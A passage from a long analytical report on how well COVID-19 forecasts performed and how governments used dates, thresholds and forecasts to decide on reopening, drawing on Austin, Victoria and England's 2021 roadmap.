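The main reason is less flattering to the forecasters, because much of a death forecast concerns infections that have already happened. Using the average delays given earlier in this report, and taking about eight days from infection to a reported case, one can work out when the people in each forecast caught the virus:

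| Figure | Two weeks ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 6 days after the forecast date | About 20 days after |
| Hospital admissions | 4–6 days after | 18–20 days after |
| Deaths | 3–11 days before | 3–11 days after |

A good forecast of deaths two weeks ahead depends mostly on a good estimate of past infections. Lopez and colleagues point out that deaths were easier to forecast than cases but come too late to guide a quick response. Hospital admissions would suit a reopening decision better than either, but none of the four evaluations scored forecasts of them. Lopez and colleagues cite good results for hospital forecasts in France, where the models could again use local case reports.

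### Why combined forecasts did better

The ensemble forecast of US deaths was the single best forecast less often than any other model. But it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of the outcomes, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Individual models were very accurate at some times and very inaccurate at others, and nobody could tell in advance which it would be. Averaging the models cancels some of their errors. It also tends to widen the prediction intervals, which helps because most teams' intervals were too narrow.

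An ensemble's accuracy depends heavily on how its forecasts are averaged. The European hub at first took the mean of the models, then switched to the median in July 2021 because a few extreme forecasts were producing very wide intervals. When Sherratt and colleagues recalculated both versions for the whole year, the mean ensemble for deaths one week ahead had 1.81 times the baseline's score, and the median ensemble 0.61 times. The models and their ranking kept changing, and giving more weight to those with a good record made little difference to the median ensemble.

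In Germany and Poland, the ensemble performed well but did not clearly beat the best single models, and *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* finds that ensembles were not superior. That paper compares only central forecasts, so it does not show whether ensembles had better-calibrated prediction intervals. An ensemble also can't correct an error that all its members share, as the Austrian consortium had found.

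In the US hub, a deep-learning model from Georgia Tech forecast deaths respectably, with a relative score of 0.75 and 95% intervals that contained 84% of the outcomes. A model based on the mechanics of transmission did better, with 0.63 and 93%. For cases, a combination of three machine-learning models called LNQ-ens1 outperformed every other entry on most measures, including the hub's own ensemble. Its makers set the weights by hand each week, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the algorithms. They also stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, in which the remaining forecasters did badly. These results give no reason to think that machine learning had solved the problem of forecasting sudden changes. To show that it had, a newer method would need a record of live forecasts through such a wave.

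### Turning points

Averages over a year and a half include many quiet weeks. The forecasts were worst in the weeks when the trend changed, which matter more to a government thinking about reopening.

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of R to sort the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most teams did worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. Teams generally forecast too few cases during the rising phase and too many during the falling phase. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when the increase was about to end.

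Death forecasts had the same bias. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

Many of the models estimate the growth rate from recent weeks and carry it forward, so their forecasts reflect a change only once it is in the data. On 19 October 2020, forecasts for Germany ranged from a return to the low case numbers of earlier weeks to exponential growth. Several teams had detected the rise, but then a partial lockdown and new testing rules flattened the curve, and most forecasts overshot. A forecast that averaged people's judgements was among the quickest to adapt. Those people could read about the new restrictions before any effect was visible in the case counts.

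A follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. This time many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but the rebound the Alpha variant caused in March was again hard to predict. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, find that policy changes also make forecasts less accurate. This is a problem for decisions about reopening, because lifting restrictions is itself a policy change and may well start a new trend.

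*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applies a growth-curve model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had two waves. The model could identify the three turning points only five to ten days after they happened.

Cramer and colleagues point out that if turning points are scored separately, a model that predicts a sharp reversal every week will look very good in the few weeks when one occurs. The evaluation also has to count the ordinary weeks, or it will reward false alarms.

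### Can anyone forecast the peak?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can precisely forecast the peak or the end of an epidemic that is still growing. They added a confined group to a standard epidemic model. Each day, a share q of the people who are still mixing go into confinement, and a share p of those confined come out again, because they do essential work or break the rules. Eventually a fraction p/(p + q) of the people who could catch the virus are still mixing. If R₀ is the reproduction number before the lockdown, then under lockdown R settles at

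R = R₀ × p/(p + q)

If the reproduction number under lockdown is below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is above 1, growth slows and then continues at a lower exponential rate until immunity stops it. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend after a lockdown begins does not show that a peak is coming.

The model, fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, matched the past well, but only 26% of the plausible parameter values led to a peak. With the rest, the lockdown only slowed the epidemic. Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't show the 26% was wrong, because the forecast assumed the existing measures would stay unchanged, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March.

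Their formula can produce very different futures that look similar at the start. With the typical values from the fit, q is 6.2% a day and p is 0.7%, and cases keep growing. If p is 0.1% instead, cases peak about 54 days after confinement began. On 29 March, 18 days into confinement, the two curves differ by only 8%, which is easily lost in the noise of daily reporting. Six weeks later, the growing curve is three times as high as the other.

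Better data would help only partly. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, and the range of possible futures still widened quickly. Using more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even three weeks after the Spanish peak, the estimated date on which cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by around three months.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because the fitted values imply that people stay infectious for 48 days on average. This is far too long for COVID-19, probably because the model relied on official records of recoveries and deaths. The argument still holds as long as a lockdown leaves R near 1, where a small error in the estimate is enough to change the forecast from decline to growth. It applies less where R is clearly below 1 or where other evidence is available, such as the contact survey that British modellers used in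 April 2020. It does not rule out making short-term forecasts or giving probabilities for different peak dates.

Chance also limits how accurately small outbreaks can be forecast. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* assumes that the forecaster knows the rates of infection and recovery perfectly. Even so, in a simple model of a shrinking outbreak, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the average size when each person infects more than about 0.41 others on average. Chance largely averages out over thousands of cases but not over a handful, which may be one reason US case forecasts were generally worse for small counties than for states.

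### Did forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner had judged the forecasts much more harshly in June 2020, in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things, and argued that the errors did harm. Hospitals had emptied their wards for waves of patients who mostly never came, while people with heart attacks stayed away. In one of their examples, a Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

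Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. Pandemic deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total, so a single number describes them poorly even when it is right. Small errors in a growth rate become huge errors in deaths, and on balance they raise the expected toll. A forecast may also be a warning, and if people act on it, it can't be judged by its later accuracy. Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should plan for extreme outcomes, as the Dutch do with their dykes.

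Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers don't rely on single numbers, and that the fat tail came from a list of the 72 most noticed epidemics in history, which leaves out countless small ones. They accepted an immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but compared a prolonged one to fire insurance that costs more than the house.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts, but admitted that forecasting a whole distribution is "really hard". He objected that the critics had relied on the much-publicised model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which he considered unrepresentative of serious work. He also noted that Ioannidis himself had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. A later version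 of the critics' paper acknowledges Ioannidis's failed forecasts. Gelman had an interest too, and disclosed that he had helped with some of the Imperial College modelling he defended.

The later hub evaluations settle part of this dispute. Combined forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead were clearly better than a naive guess, so the charge of failure is wrong about them. It is largely right about case forecasts in periods of rapid change. A later IHME model beat the baseline for deaths, with a relative score of 0.79, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the outcomes. The defence that a forecast is a warning applies best to long-range projections. It hardly excuses a bad forecast for next week, because most of the people who will be counted by then have already caught the virus. It only partly excuses the forecast for Georgia, because the state did reopen, although its residents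 may have been more careful than the model assumed.

### The horizon a reopening decision needs

A forecast used to decide whether to lift restrictions has to cover the time until the next review, plus the average of eight to ten days between infection and hospital admission. At the start of the first lockdown, English law allowed at most three weeks between reviews, so a forecast of hospital admissions had to reach about 30 days ahead. With five weeks between reviews, as in England's 2021 rules, it had to reach about 44 days. Both figures are slightly too low, because infections continue within households after restrictions return.

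Case forecasts were useful for one week and sometimes two, which covers about the first six days of infections after a reopening. Death forecasts were useful for four weeks, but deaths occur so long after infection that these forecasts add a few days at most. A minister who reopened would commit the country to at least three weeks of new infections with a dependable forecast for only about the first week, and that forecast would be least reliable if reopening changed the trend.

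The forecasts could still help answer the narrower question of whether hospitals had room for people who were already infected and would soon need admission. If hospitals lacked room, the minister had a good reason to delay reopening. Otherwise, the case for reopening depended on how many contacts people would have afterwards. Extrapolating the trend under lockdown could not predict this.

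## Reopening by date, by threshold or by forecast

No forecast is reliable for the weeks after a reopening, so a government has to decide in advance what would justify lifting restrictions and what would bring them back. It can use any of four kinds of rule, or combine them. The examples below are invented.

| Rule | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | Restaurants reopen on 1 June |
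| Threshold | A current indicator | Restaurants reopen when hospital admissions fall below 20 a day |
| Forecast trigger | A forecast, or the probability of an outcome | Restaurants reopen when the chance that intensive care overflows within six weeks is below 5% |
| Planned alternation | A repeating timetable | Restaurants open for four days in every fourteen |

### Fixed dates

With a fixed reopening date, a restaurant can order food and recall its staff, and parents know when they can go back to work. The date also doesn't depend on data that may be late or faulty. But the epidemic may not have shrunk enough by then. In 2021 the Australian state of Victoria imposed three short lockdowns and announced an end date for each. The first ended as announced, but the government extended each of the others by a week, according to *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria,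 Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023).

*Predicted Effects of Stopping COVID-19 Lockdown on Italian Hospital Demand* (Bollon, Paganini and colleagues, 2020) compares two timetables for leaving Italy's first lockdown, assuming that R was 0.9 during it. In the intermittent plan, Italy lifts the lockdown for May and reimposes it from 31 May to 1 September. R rises to 1.3 two weeks after reopening and later returns to 0.9. In the gradual plan, R rises by 0.1 every 30 days from 1 May until it reaches 1.3.

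| | Intermittent plan | Gradual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Highest demand for intensive care, compared with the April 2020 peak | 61% (40–81%) | 95% (71–121%) |
| Highest demand for other hospital beds, compared with the April 2020 peak | 133% (94–171%) | 237% (191–282%) |
| When demand is highest | Early July | End of August, still rising |

The intermittent plan has one open month and three closed ones, while the gradual plan never closes anything again and keeps easing as the wards fill up. The gradual plan lacks the check between steps that makes staged relaxation safer than a timetable, so its results don't show that gradual lifting is more dangerous. The assumed values of R also look too high in hindsight. Data in *When can physical distancing be relaxed?* (Wibowo, 2021) show that until 29 August, Italy's daily cases stayed below their average for the epidemic so far.

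### Why a threshold has to sit well below capacity

A threshold ties the decision to the state of the epidemic, and anyone can check whether the country has reached it. The usual problem is that the decision comes too late, because the indicator reflects infections that happened some time ago.

Suppose that hospital admissions double every week and a new restriction takes 14 days to show in them. Admissions double twice more after the government gives the order, so they rise fourfold. If hospitals can take at most 400 patients a day, the government has to act by the time they are taking 100. More generally, if D is the doubling time and L is the delay, admissions grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) after the order, and

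highest safe trigger = capacity ÷ 2^(L/D)

This gives the following triggers, as a share of the admissions that hospitals can handle:

| Doubling time | 14-day delay | 21-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5 days | 14% | 5% |
| 7 days | 25% | 13% |
| 14 days | 50% | 35% |

Britain was near the top of this table in March 2020. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March, put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at three to five days and the delay at two to three weeks. Those figures imply a further rise of 7-fold to 128-fold. The upper figure is extreme, since people had already begun to reduce their contacts. But the committee thought London's intensive-care units would very likely overflow by the end of the month even if the government acted that day.

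The trigger has to be lower still when governments watch a seven-day average, as they usually do. When admissions double weekly, this average is only 76% of the latest day's figure, so the trigger drops from 25% of capacity to 19%. A trigger based on occupied beds also has to be lower, because beds stay full after admissions have peaked. If each patient stays ten days and admissions eventually halve every 15.5 days, the number of occupied beds rises 5.4-fold after the order, so the trigger has to be at 18% of capacity or lower.

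Governments may also hesitate when the trigger is reached. *A modelling analysis of the effectiveness of second wave COVID-19 response strategies* points out that they are reluctant to order a strict lockdown because it is very disruptive, and that the virus spreads unseen before diagnoses rise.

The threshold for reopening also matters because it affects how much time a government has before it must act again. If the trigger for closing is 100 admissions a day, a country that reopens at 50 is one doubling away from it, while one that reopens at 10 is more than three away. R alone does not measure this margin. England began easing in May 2020 with the aim of keeping R at or below 1, although the government's scientific advisers warned that infections were still too common. Using deaths up to 12 June, Ziauddeen and colleagues could not detect any effect of the 1 June easing, yet England eased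 further on 15 June and 4 July.

### Imperial College's on and off triggers

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) tested threshold rules for Great Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published on 16 March and known as Report 9. Their model simulates individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. When the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passes an "on" trigger, the whole population starts distancing, and schools and universities close. These measures end when the number falls below an "off" trigger. People with symptoms isolate at home throughout, and their households quarantine.

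The results below assume that R would be 2.4 without any measures and that the off trigger is a quarter of the on trigger. Britain had room for about 5,000 patients in intensive care.

| On trigger (new intensive-care patients a week) | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive-care beds | Share of time with distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
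| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Raising the trigger from the lowest value to the highest more than quadruples deaths but hardly shortens the restrictions. Over two years, the growth in infections during open periods has to cancel out the decline during closed ones. The number of closed days this takes depends on R in each period, not on how many people are infected, so a high trigger mostly repeats the same cycle with more people ill.

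Ferguson and colleagues advised imposing restrictions before intensive-care admissions exceeded 200 a week. With stays of ten days, that is fewer than 290 occupied beds, or under 6% of capacity. The threshold for lifting restrictions mattered less. When restrictions began at 200 admissions a week, raising the threshold for lifting them from 50 to 150 increased projected deaths from 24,000 to 30,000 but did not affect peak demand or the total time under restrictions.

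They considered hospital triggers more robust than lockdowns of fixed length, because a trigger adjusts the restrictions if the virus spreads faster than expected. But the simulation assumes that every lockdown works as well as the first. It also leaves out the economic cost, which would be high with restrictions in force over two thirds of the time.

### Austin's staged alerts

The Austin, Texas, metropolitan area, with about 2.2 million people, began using a system like this in May 2020. Its modellers chose hospital admissions as the indicator because case counts depended on testing and deaths lagged too far behind infections.

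Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) started with only two states, locked down and relaxed, in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. In their model, a lockdown begins when hospital admissions average more than 80 a day over seven days, or 215 from October 2020 onwards. It ends only when admissions fall below the trigger and COVID-19 patients occupy less than 60% of the available beds. The second condition guards against reopening while hospitals are still full. This rule required about 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021. A more cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day added more than 150 days.

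Immunity explains why this result differs from Report 9, where a lower trigger added little time under restrictions. The Austin model projected that 79% of the population would have had the virus by October 2021, so a higher trigger ended the epidemic sooner. In the suppression scenarios of Report 9, most people were still susceptible after two years. A low trigger is therefore much more attractive to a government that expects a vaccine. The Austin rule was also projected to result in nearly 3,000 deaths, even if people at high risk cut their exposure by 95%. If they cut it by only 80%, the best triggers fell to 30 and 110, lockdown lasted 346 days and deaths more than doubled.

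*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to four stages. The city moves to yellow when the seven-day average of admissions reaches 10 a day, to orange at 20 and to red, a stay-at-home order, at 120. The same thresholds apply when admissions fall, and each stage lasts at least two weeks. The researchers used a computer to find the thresholds that minimised the total cost of restrictions while keeping intensive-care patients within 331 beds in at least 95% of 300 simulations. They then tested the rule and several alternatives on 300 new simulations.

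| Rule | Strictest stage begins at | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Based on France's thresholds | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

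The French rule failed because 60% of capacity leaves too little room for people who are already infected and will need hospital care. The Harvard rule was safe but kept the city closed three times as long as Austin's. The comparison favoured Austin's rule because the researchers had tuned it in the same model they used for the test. They had also assumed that each stage costs ten times as much per day as the one below it. A smaller cost gap between the orange and red stages would favour stricter measures earlier.

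In October 2020 Austin's hospitals reduced their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The modellers recalculated the triggers and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. Austin moved to red on 23 December and stayed there until 9 February. The number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. With the original triggers, the city would probably have run out of beds.

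By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which includes Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues credit the system with some of this difference, but Austin differs from the rest of Texas in other ways, and comparing death rates does not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the system.

### Triggers on a forecast

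Austin's system already relies on a kind of forecast, because the modellers calculated the chance of an overflow in advance and turned it into a few numbers the public could follow. A government can instead recalculate that chance at every review and act on it directly, much as Austria did when deciding on stay-at-home orders. This kind of rule can account for the current growth rate and the number of free beds, whereas any fixed threshold suits only one doubling time.

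Reopening by forecast also makes the decision depend on the forecast being right. In late June 2020, reported cases in Victoria appeared to fall. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (Moss, Price and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that corrected for late reports in the usual way, but the delays had just become longer. The model's 8 July forecast showed cases falling, and even its 95% interval was below the case numbers that followed. Melbourne, the state capital, had gone into lockdown the day before, and the wave went on to peak at around 450 local infections a day. A rule that reopened when the forecast was favourable could have ended the lockdown almost immediately.

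Wibowo proposes a much simpler forecast trigger for countries that cannot estimate R well. A government can consider reopening once daily cases have fallen below their average since the epidemic began. It then calculates the probability that tomorrow's cases will be at or below a target. Using data up to 30 June 2020 and a target of 500 cases a day, the probability was 69% for France, 53% for Italy and 41% for Germany. An official can do the calculation in a spreadsheet, but a probability for tomorrow is of little help with a decision whose effects take weeks to appear. Comparing daily cases with their average is more useful. Indonesia's cases had not fallen below their average when the country began to relax restrictions on 1 June 2020, and they kept rising until January 2021.

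### Four days at work, ten days at home

Planned alternation repeats a timetable of work and lockdown for months, which removes the need to decide when to reopen. Uri Alon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel proposed two days of work and five of lockdown each week or, preferably, four days of work followed by ten at home. The schedule relies on the delay between catching the virus and passing it on. People infected during the four working days are mostly infectious during the ten days at home, and many have stopped being infectious by the time they return.

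Suppose R is 2 under open conditions and 0.6 under lockdown. If people work for four days of each fortnight and lock down for the other ten, the average R is (4 × 2 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 14 = 1. The timing of infectiousness then brings R below 1, so the epidemic shrinks.

*Post-lockdown abatement of COVID-19 by fast periodic switching* argues for such timetables because businesses can plan around them and a misleading week of data cannot set off a lockdown. The government can still change the number of working days slowly, using data averaged over longer periods. *Alternating quarantine for sustainable epidemic mitigation* (Meidan, Schulmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which half the population is active one week and the other half the next, so that some people are always at work.

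The evidence for these schemes comes from simulations, and the schemes fail if the virus spreads too easily on open days. *Particle modeling of the spreading of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* simulates an epidemic that initially doubles every 2.5 days. With four days open and ten closed, active cases still climbed until day 130. With one week open and two closed, they peaked at a similar level on day 110. People might also postpone visits and shopping until the open days, which would raise R on those days. *Exit strategies from lockdowns due to COVID-19*, a review of reopening studies, also notes the logistical difficulties. A factory with continuous production or a restaurant with fresh stock can't easily close for ten days at a time.

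Open periods can be much longer if R stays only slightly above 1. *Three pre-vaccine responses to Covid-like epidemics* simulates a city of ten million people where R is 1.2 after reopening and a 20-day lockdown begins when new cases reach 4,000 a day. The second lockdown comes seven to eight months after the first reopening. Lockdowns in this scheme start at a threshold and end after a fixed time.

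### Feedback control

Any of these rules works better if the government keeps correcting it. In feedback control, the government uses the latest data at each review to estimate the state of the epidemic, forecasts what each available policy would do, and applies the best one only until the next review. The forecast can be wrong about the distant future without doing much harm, because the government will replace it before then.

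Suppose hospitals admit 50 patients a day, can handle 400, and R is 1. The government eases restrictions and expects R to rise to 1.1, but it rises to 1.3. The generation interval is five days, and patients enter hospital ten days after infection. At a review four weeks later, admissions are about 129 a day, compared with a forecast of 70. If the government now brings R below 1, admissions peak at about 217 a day. If it waits another four weeks to do so, they peak at about 944.

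The forecast was badly wrong, but the first review kept hospitals from being overwhelmed because it took place once the error was visible and while a correction could still work. If the government had eased several restrictions during those four weeks, it would also have struggled to tell which ones to reverse.

A government that relaxes restrictions as soon as admissions fall and tightens them as soon as admissions rise is always reacting to old infections, and this delay can make it overcorrect in both directions. The separate on and off triggers in Report 9 and the two-week minimum in Austin both slow down these swings.

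Austin's modellers checked their assumptions every week and nearly always found that the existing triggers still worked, even if slightly different ones would have been better. Only the loss of intensive-care beds in October 2020 required a change.

### Victoria's roadmap

Victoria combined dates with thresholds when it planned the end of Melbourne's long lockdown. *Victoria's roadmap for reopening* (Victorian Government, 2020) scheduled each of the next three steps for a set date or for when the state met the threshold, whichever was later.

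| Step | Earliest date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 28 September | Average of 30–50 new cases a day in Melbourne over 14 days |
| Third | 26 October | Statewide average below 5 a day over 14 days, and fewer than 5 cases of unknown source in that time |
| Last | 23 November | No new cases for 14 days |
| "COVID Normal" | None | No new cases for 28 days, no active cases, and no outbreaks of concern in other states |

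The low threshold for the third step, when shops and restaurants were to reopen, came from simulations by Thompson, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) in *Emerging from lockdown*. They ran their model 1,000 times for each of several thresholds. Restrictions had to return before Christmas in more than 60% of the runs if Victoria eased at an average of 25 cases a day, and in 3% if it eased at five. The model could not count cases of unknown source, so its results could not support the part of the threshold that limited them.

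Abeysuriya, Delport and colleagues (2020) compared reopening by date with reopening by threshold in *COVID-19 Mathematical Modelling of resurgence risk*. They simulated lifting nearly all restrictions at once and counted how often cases exceeded 100 a day within four weeks. This happened in 86% of runs when Victoria reopened on 14 September and 41% when it reopened on 28 September. Among the runs with fewer than ten cases a day on 28 September, it happened in 17%. Two more weeks of lockdown more than halved the risk on average, but the case count on the day was still a much better guide to the risk than the date. The actual risk was probably lower, because Victoria's roadmap lifted restrictions in steps and people could become more careful as cases rose.

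The planned date sometimes delayed reopening in Melbourne. The city's case average fell below 50 on 17 September (The Conversation, 2020), but the second step didn't begin until the end of 27 September, when the average was 22.1. Daniel Andrews, the state's premier, then dropped the dates for the remaining steps. Under the Premier of Victoria's *Statement From The Premier* (2020), issued that day, only case numbers would trigger a review of those steps, which had to be at least three weeks apart. The third step was possible by mid-October.

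Cases stopped falling, and on 9 October McVernon and McCaw (2020), in *Sorry Melbourne. The chance of reaching an average 5 COVID-19 cases*, put the chance of meeting the target by 19 October at under 50%. Four days later it was mathematically impossible, according to Blakely (2020), in *So, Victoria, what do we do now?*. Blakely, who had worked on the simulations behind the roadmap, thought reopening at ten cases a day might be worth the 10% risk of a third wave by Christmas, because it would spare people more lockdown. But if cases had levelled off after the last easing, another easing would probably make them rise, and his newer simulations kept going in and out of lockdown about every 100 days. He recommended opening up a little, starting with schools.

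The Victorian government did something similar on 18 October. With two new cases that day, it allowed hairdressers to open and people to travel 25 kilometres from home. The Premier's statement set 1 November as the new date for shops and restaurants to reopen. SBS's *Melburnians allowed to travel 25km from home and socialise more freely* reported that the five-case average was no longer a condition. Reopening would instead depend on testing rates, cases of unknown source and the circumstances of new infections. This made some sense with so few cases, because five infections in one household are less worrying than five with no known link.

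A week later people expected an earlier reopening, but the Premier of Victoria postponed it to wait for about 1,000 test results from an outbreak in the northern suburbs. The next day there were no new cases, and he announced that shops and restaurants would open from the end of 27 October. The BBC's *Covid in Australia* put the lockdown at 112 days.

After all these changes, the third step came one day later than the earliest date in the original roadmap. Moss and colleagues report that the average by date of symptom onset had also fallen to five on 21 October. The original rule would have given almost the same result if the state had also met the condition on cases of unknown source. Victoria then eliminated local transmission. Two weeks before the reopening, Blakely had considered this no longer possible.

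### Notice for firms and families

The revisions in Victoria brought the reopening forward five days from 1 November but gave firms less notice. Restaurants learned on Monday, 26 October, that they could open from Wednesday. The government had planned to let staff in from 28 October to prepare their premises before customers returned, but now let them in immediately. The owner of a large restaurant with no stock might have preferred a firm date a week away to the extra days. A family waiting to see relatives would probably have preferred the earlier opening.

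Forecasts can give some of this notice without fixing a date. Moss and colleagues calculated the chance of reaching each of four thresholds by each day. For the thresholds of 25 and 5 cases a day, the forecast gave a better than even chance, about four weeks ahead, of reaching the threshold by the date it was actually reached. On 23 September, it gave a 73% chance of reaching five cases a day by 21 October, the day it happened. For the 50-case threshold, the chance was 47% three and a half weeks ahead and 64% a week later. For the ten-case threshold, it was 23% three weeks ahead and 68% a week later. A firm could use such figures to decide when to order stock if it could tolerate the forecast being wrong.

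An earliest date with conditions attached is a reasonable compromise, which England adopted in 2021 under the slogan "data not dates". People can plan knowing that nothing will open sooner, and the government remains free to wait. The main drawback is that a place that meets its threshold early, as Melbourne did in September, stays closed for longer than is needed to control the epidemic.

Changing a threshold is harder to justify than missing a date. Austin lowered its triggers because it had fewer beds and still aimed to keep patients within capacity. To protect public trust, the city did not announce the change until hospital admissions began to rise, so until then people were planning around thresholds it no longer intended to use. Victoria changed its condition openly, but only when it was about to miss the original one, which made a sensible revision look like an excuse. Both governments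 could have said at the start which new facts, such as a loss of beds or a cluster with a known source, would lead them to revise the numbers.

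## England's 2021 roadmap, step by step

England's third lockdown began in January 2021, about a month after the first vaccinations. Vaccines changed the reopening decision because each extra week of restrictions let more people gain immunity without being infected. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), published on 22 February, set out a four-step plan for leaving the lockdown, known as the roadmap. Each step had an earliest date and applied to the whole of England at once.

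*Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* (Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) reports how many adults had received vaccine doses by each date.

| Step | Date | Main changes | At least one dose | Two doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March | Schools reopen; from 29 March, six people or two households can meet outdoors | 43% | 2% |
| 2 | 12 April | Shops, hairdressers, gyms and outdoor restaurant tables open | 61% | 15% |
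| 3 | 17 May | Indoor restaurants, cinemas and hotels open; six people or two households can meet indoors | 69% | 39% |
| 4 (planned) | 21 June | All legal limits on social contact end | 82% | 60% |
| 4 (actual) | 19 July | As planned | 88% | 68% |

### Four tests without numbers

The government promised to follow "data, not dates". Before each step, ministers had to be satisfied on four points:

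- The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
- Vaccines were effective enough at preventing hospital admissions and deaths.
- Infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put unsustainable pressure on the National Health Service (NHS).
- New variants had not fundamentally changed the assessment of the risks.

None of these tests set a numerical threshold like Melbourne's five cases a day, which anyone could check, so nobody outside the British government could tell whether England had passed. Ministers could take account of new facts without changing a threshold, but they could also reach the answer they preferred. The third test needed a projection, because people could not work out from current infection rates alone how many patients would need a hospital bed after the next step.

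The plan left at least five weeks between steps: four for the effect of the last change to appear in the data and one to give notice of the next. The Conservative Party (2021), then in government, said the Chief Medical Officer thought moving faster would increase the risk of having to reimpose restrictions.

The return of outdoor meetings on 29 March was an exception. The government counted this change as part of Step 1, so it came only two weeks before Step 2. To give a week's notice, ministers had to decide on Step 2 by 5 April, too early to see any effect on hospital admissions.

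### From the model to the Monday announcement

Teams at the University of Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) modelled most of the steps. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the results reached ministers. The teams showed preliminary results to SPI-M-O, the modelling committee, a week in advance. They presented the final results on a Wednesday, using data up to Monday or Tuesday evening. On Thursday the results went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which combined them with other evidence. The Chief Medical Officer and the Chief Scientific Adviser then briefed the government, which announced its decision the following Monday. The change took effect a week later.

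At least 13 days therefore passed between the last data and the change in the rules. In early June, SPI-M-O estimated that infections were growing by 3–6% a day, which is a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in two weeks. That estimate described transmission about two weeks earlier, so a step taken on 21 June would have been based on information about four weeks old. At the same rates, infections grow by a factor of 2.3 to 5.4 in four weeks.

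The timetable also took up much of the time the government had set aside for observing each step. Warwick's June projections used data up to 4 June, 18 days after Step 3. Because of the usual delay between infection and admission, the hospital data reflected only the first eight to ten days of infections under the new rules.

The lag mattered much less before the earlier steps, when infections were falling, because it mainly meant that some restrictions lasted two weeks longer than the data justified. Keeling and colleagues also think that using two committees and several independent models made the advice more robust. The final week of the lag was deliberate, since firms needed notice.

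Officials could sometimes get advice without waiting for the committees. Angela McLean, one of SPI-M-O's chairs, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that from about December 2020 she joined the daily morning meeting of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce analysts. Through such contact, the centre of government could hear a warning sooner, though officials still had to wait just as long to see the effects of a step.

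### The Delta variant and the projections of 9 June

Warwick's projections for Step 3, dated 4 May, covered only the older variants. Two days later, health officials declared Delta a variant of concern. Step 3 went ahead on 17 May, and within about three weeks Delta was dominant.

SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (9 June 2021) estimated that R was 40–80% higher for Delta than for Alpha, the previous dominant variant. If each infected person would infect seven others in a population without immunity or precautions, R falls below 1 only when more than six in seven people are immune. England was far from that level because children were unvaccinated, many younger adults had not had a first dose, and the vaccines prevented only some infections.

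Hospitals admitted 121 COVID-19 patients on 6 June, only about five doublings below the January peak of 4,134 a day. Infections were doubling roughly every ten days, perhaps every seven.

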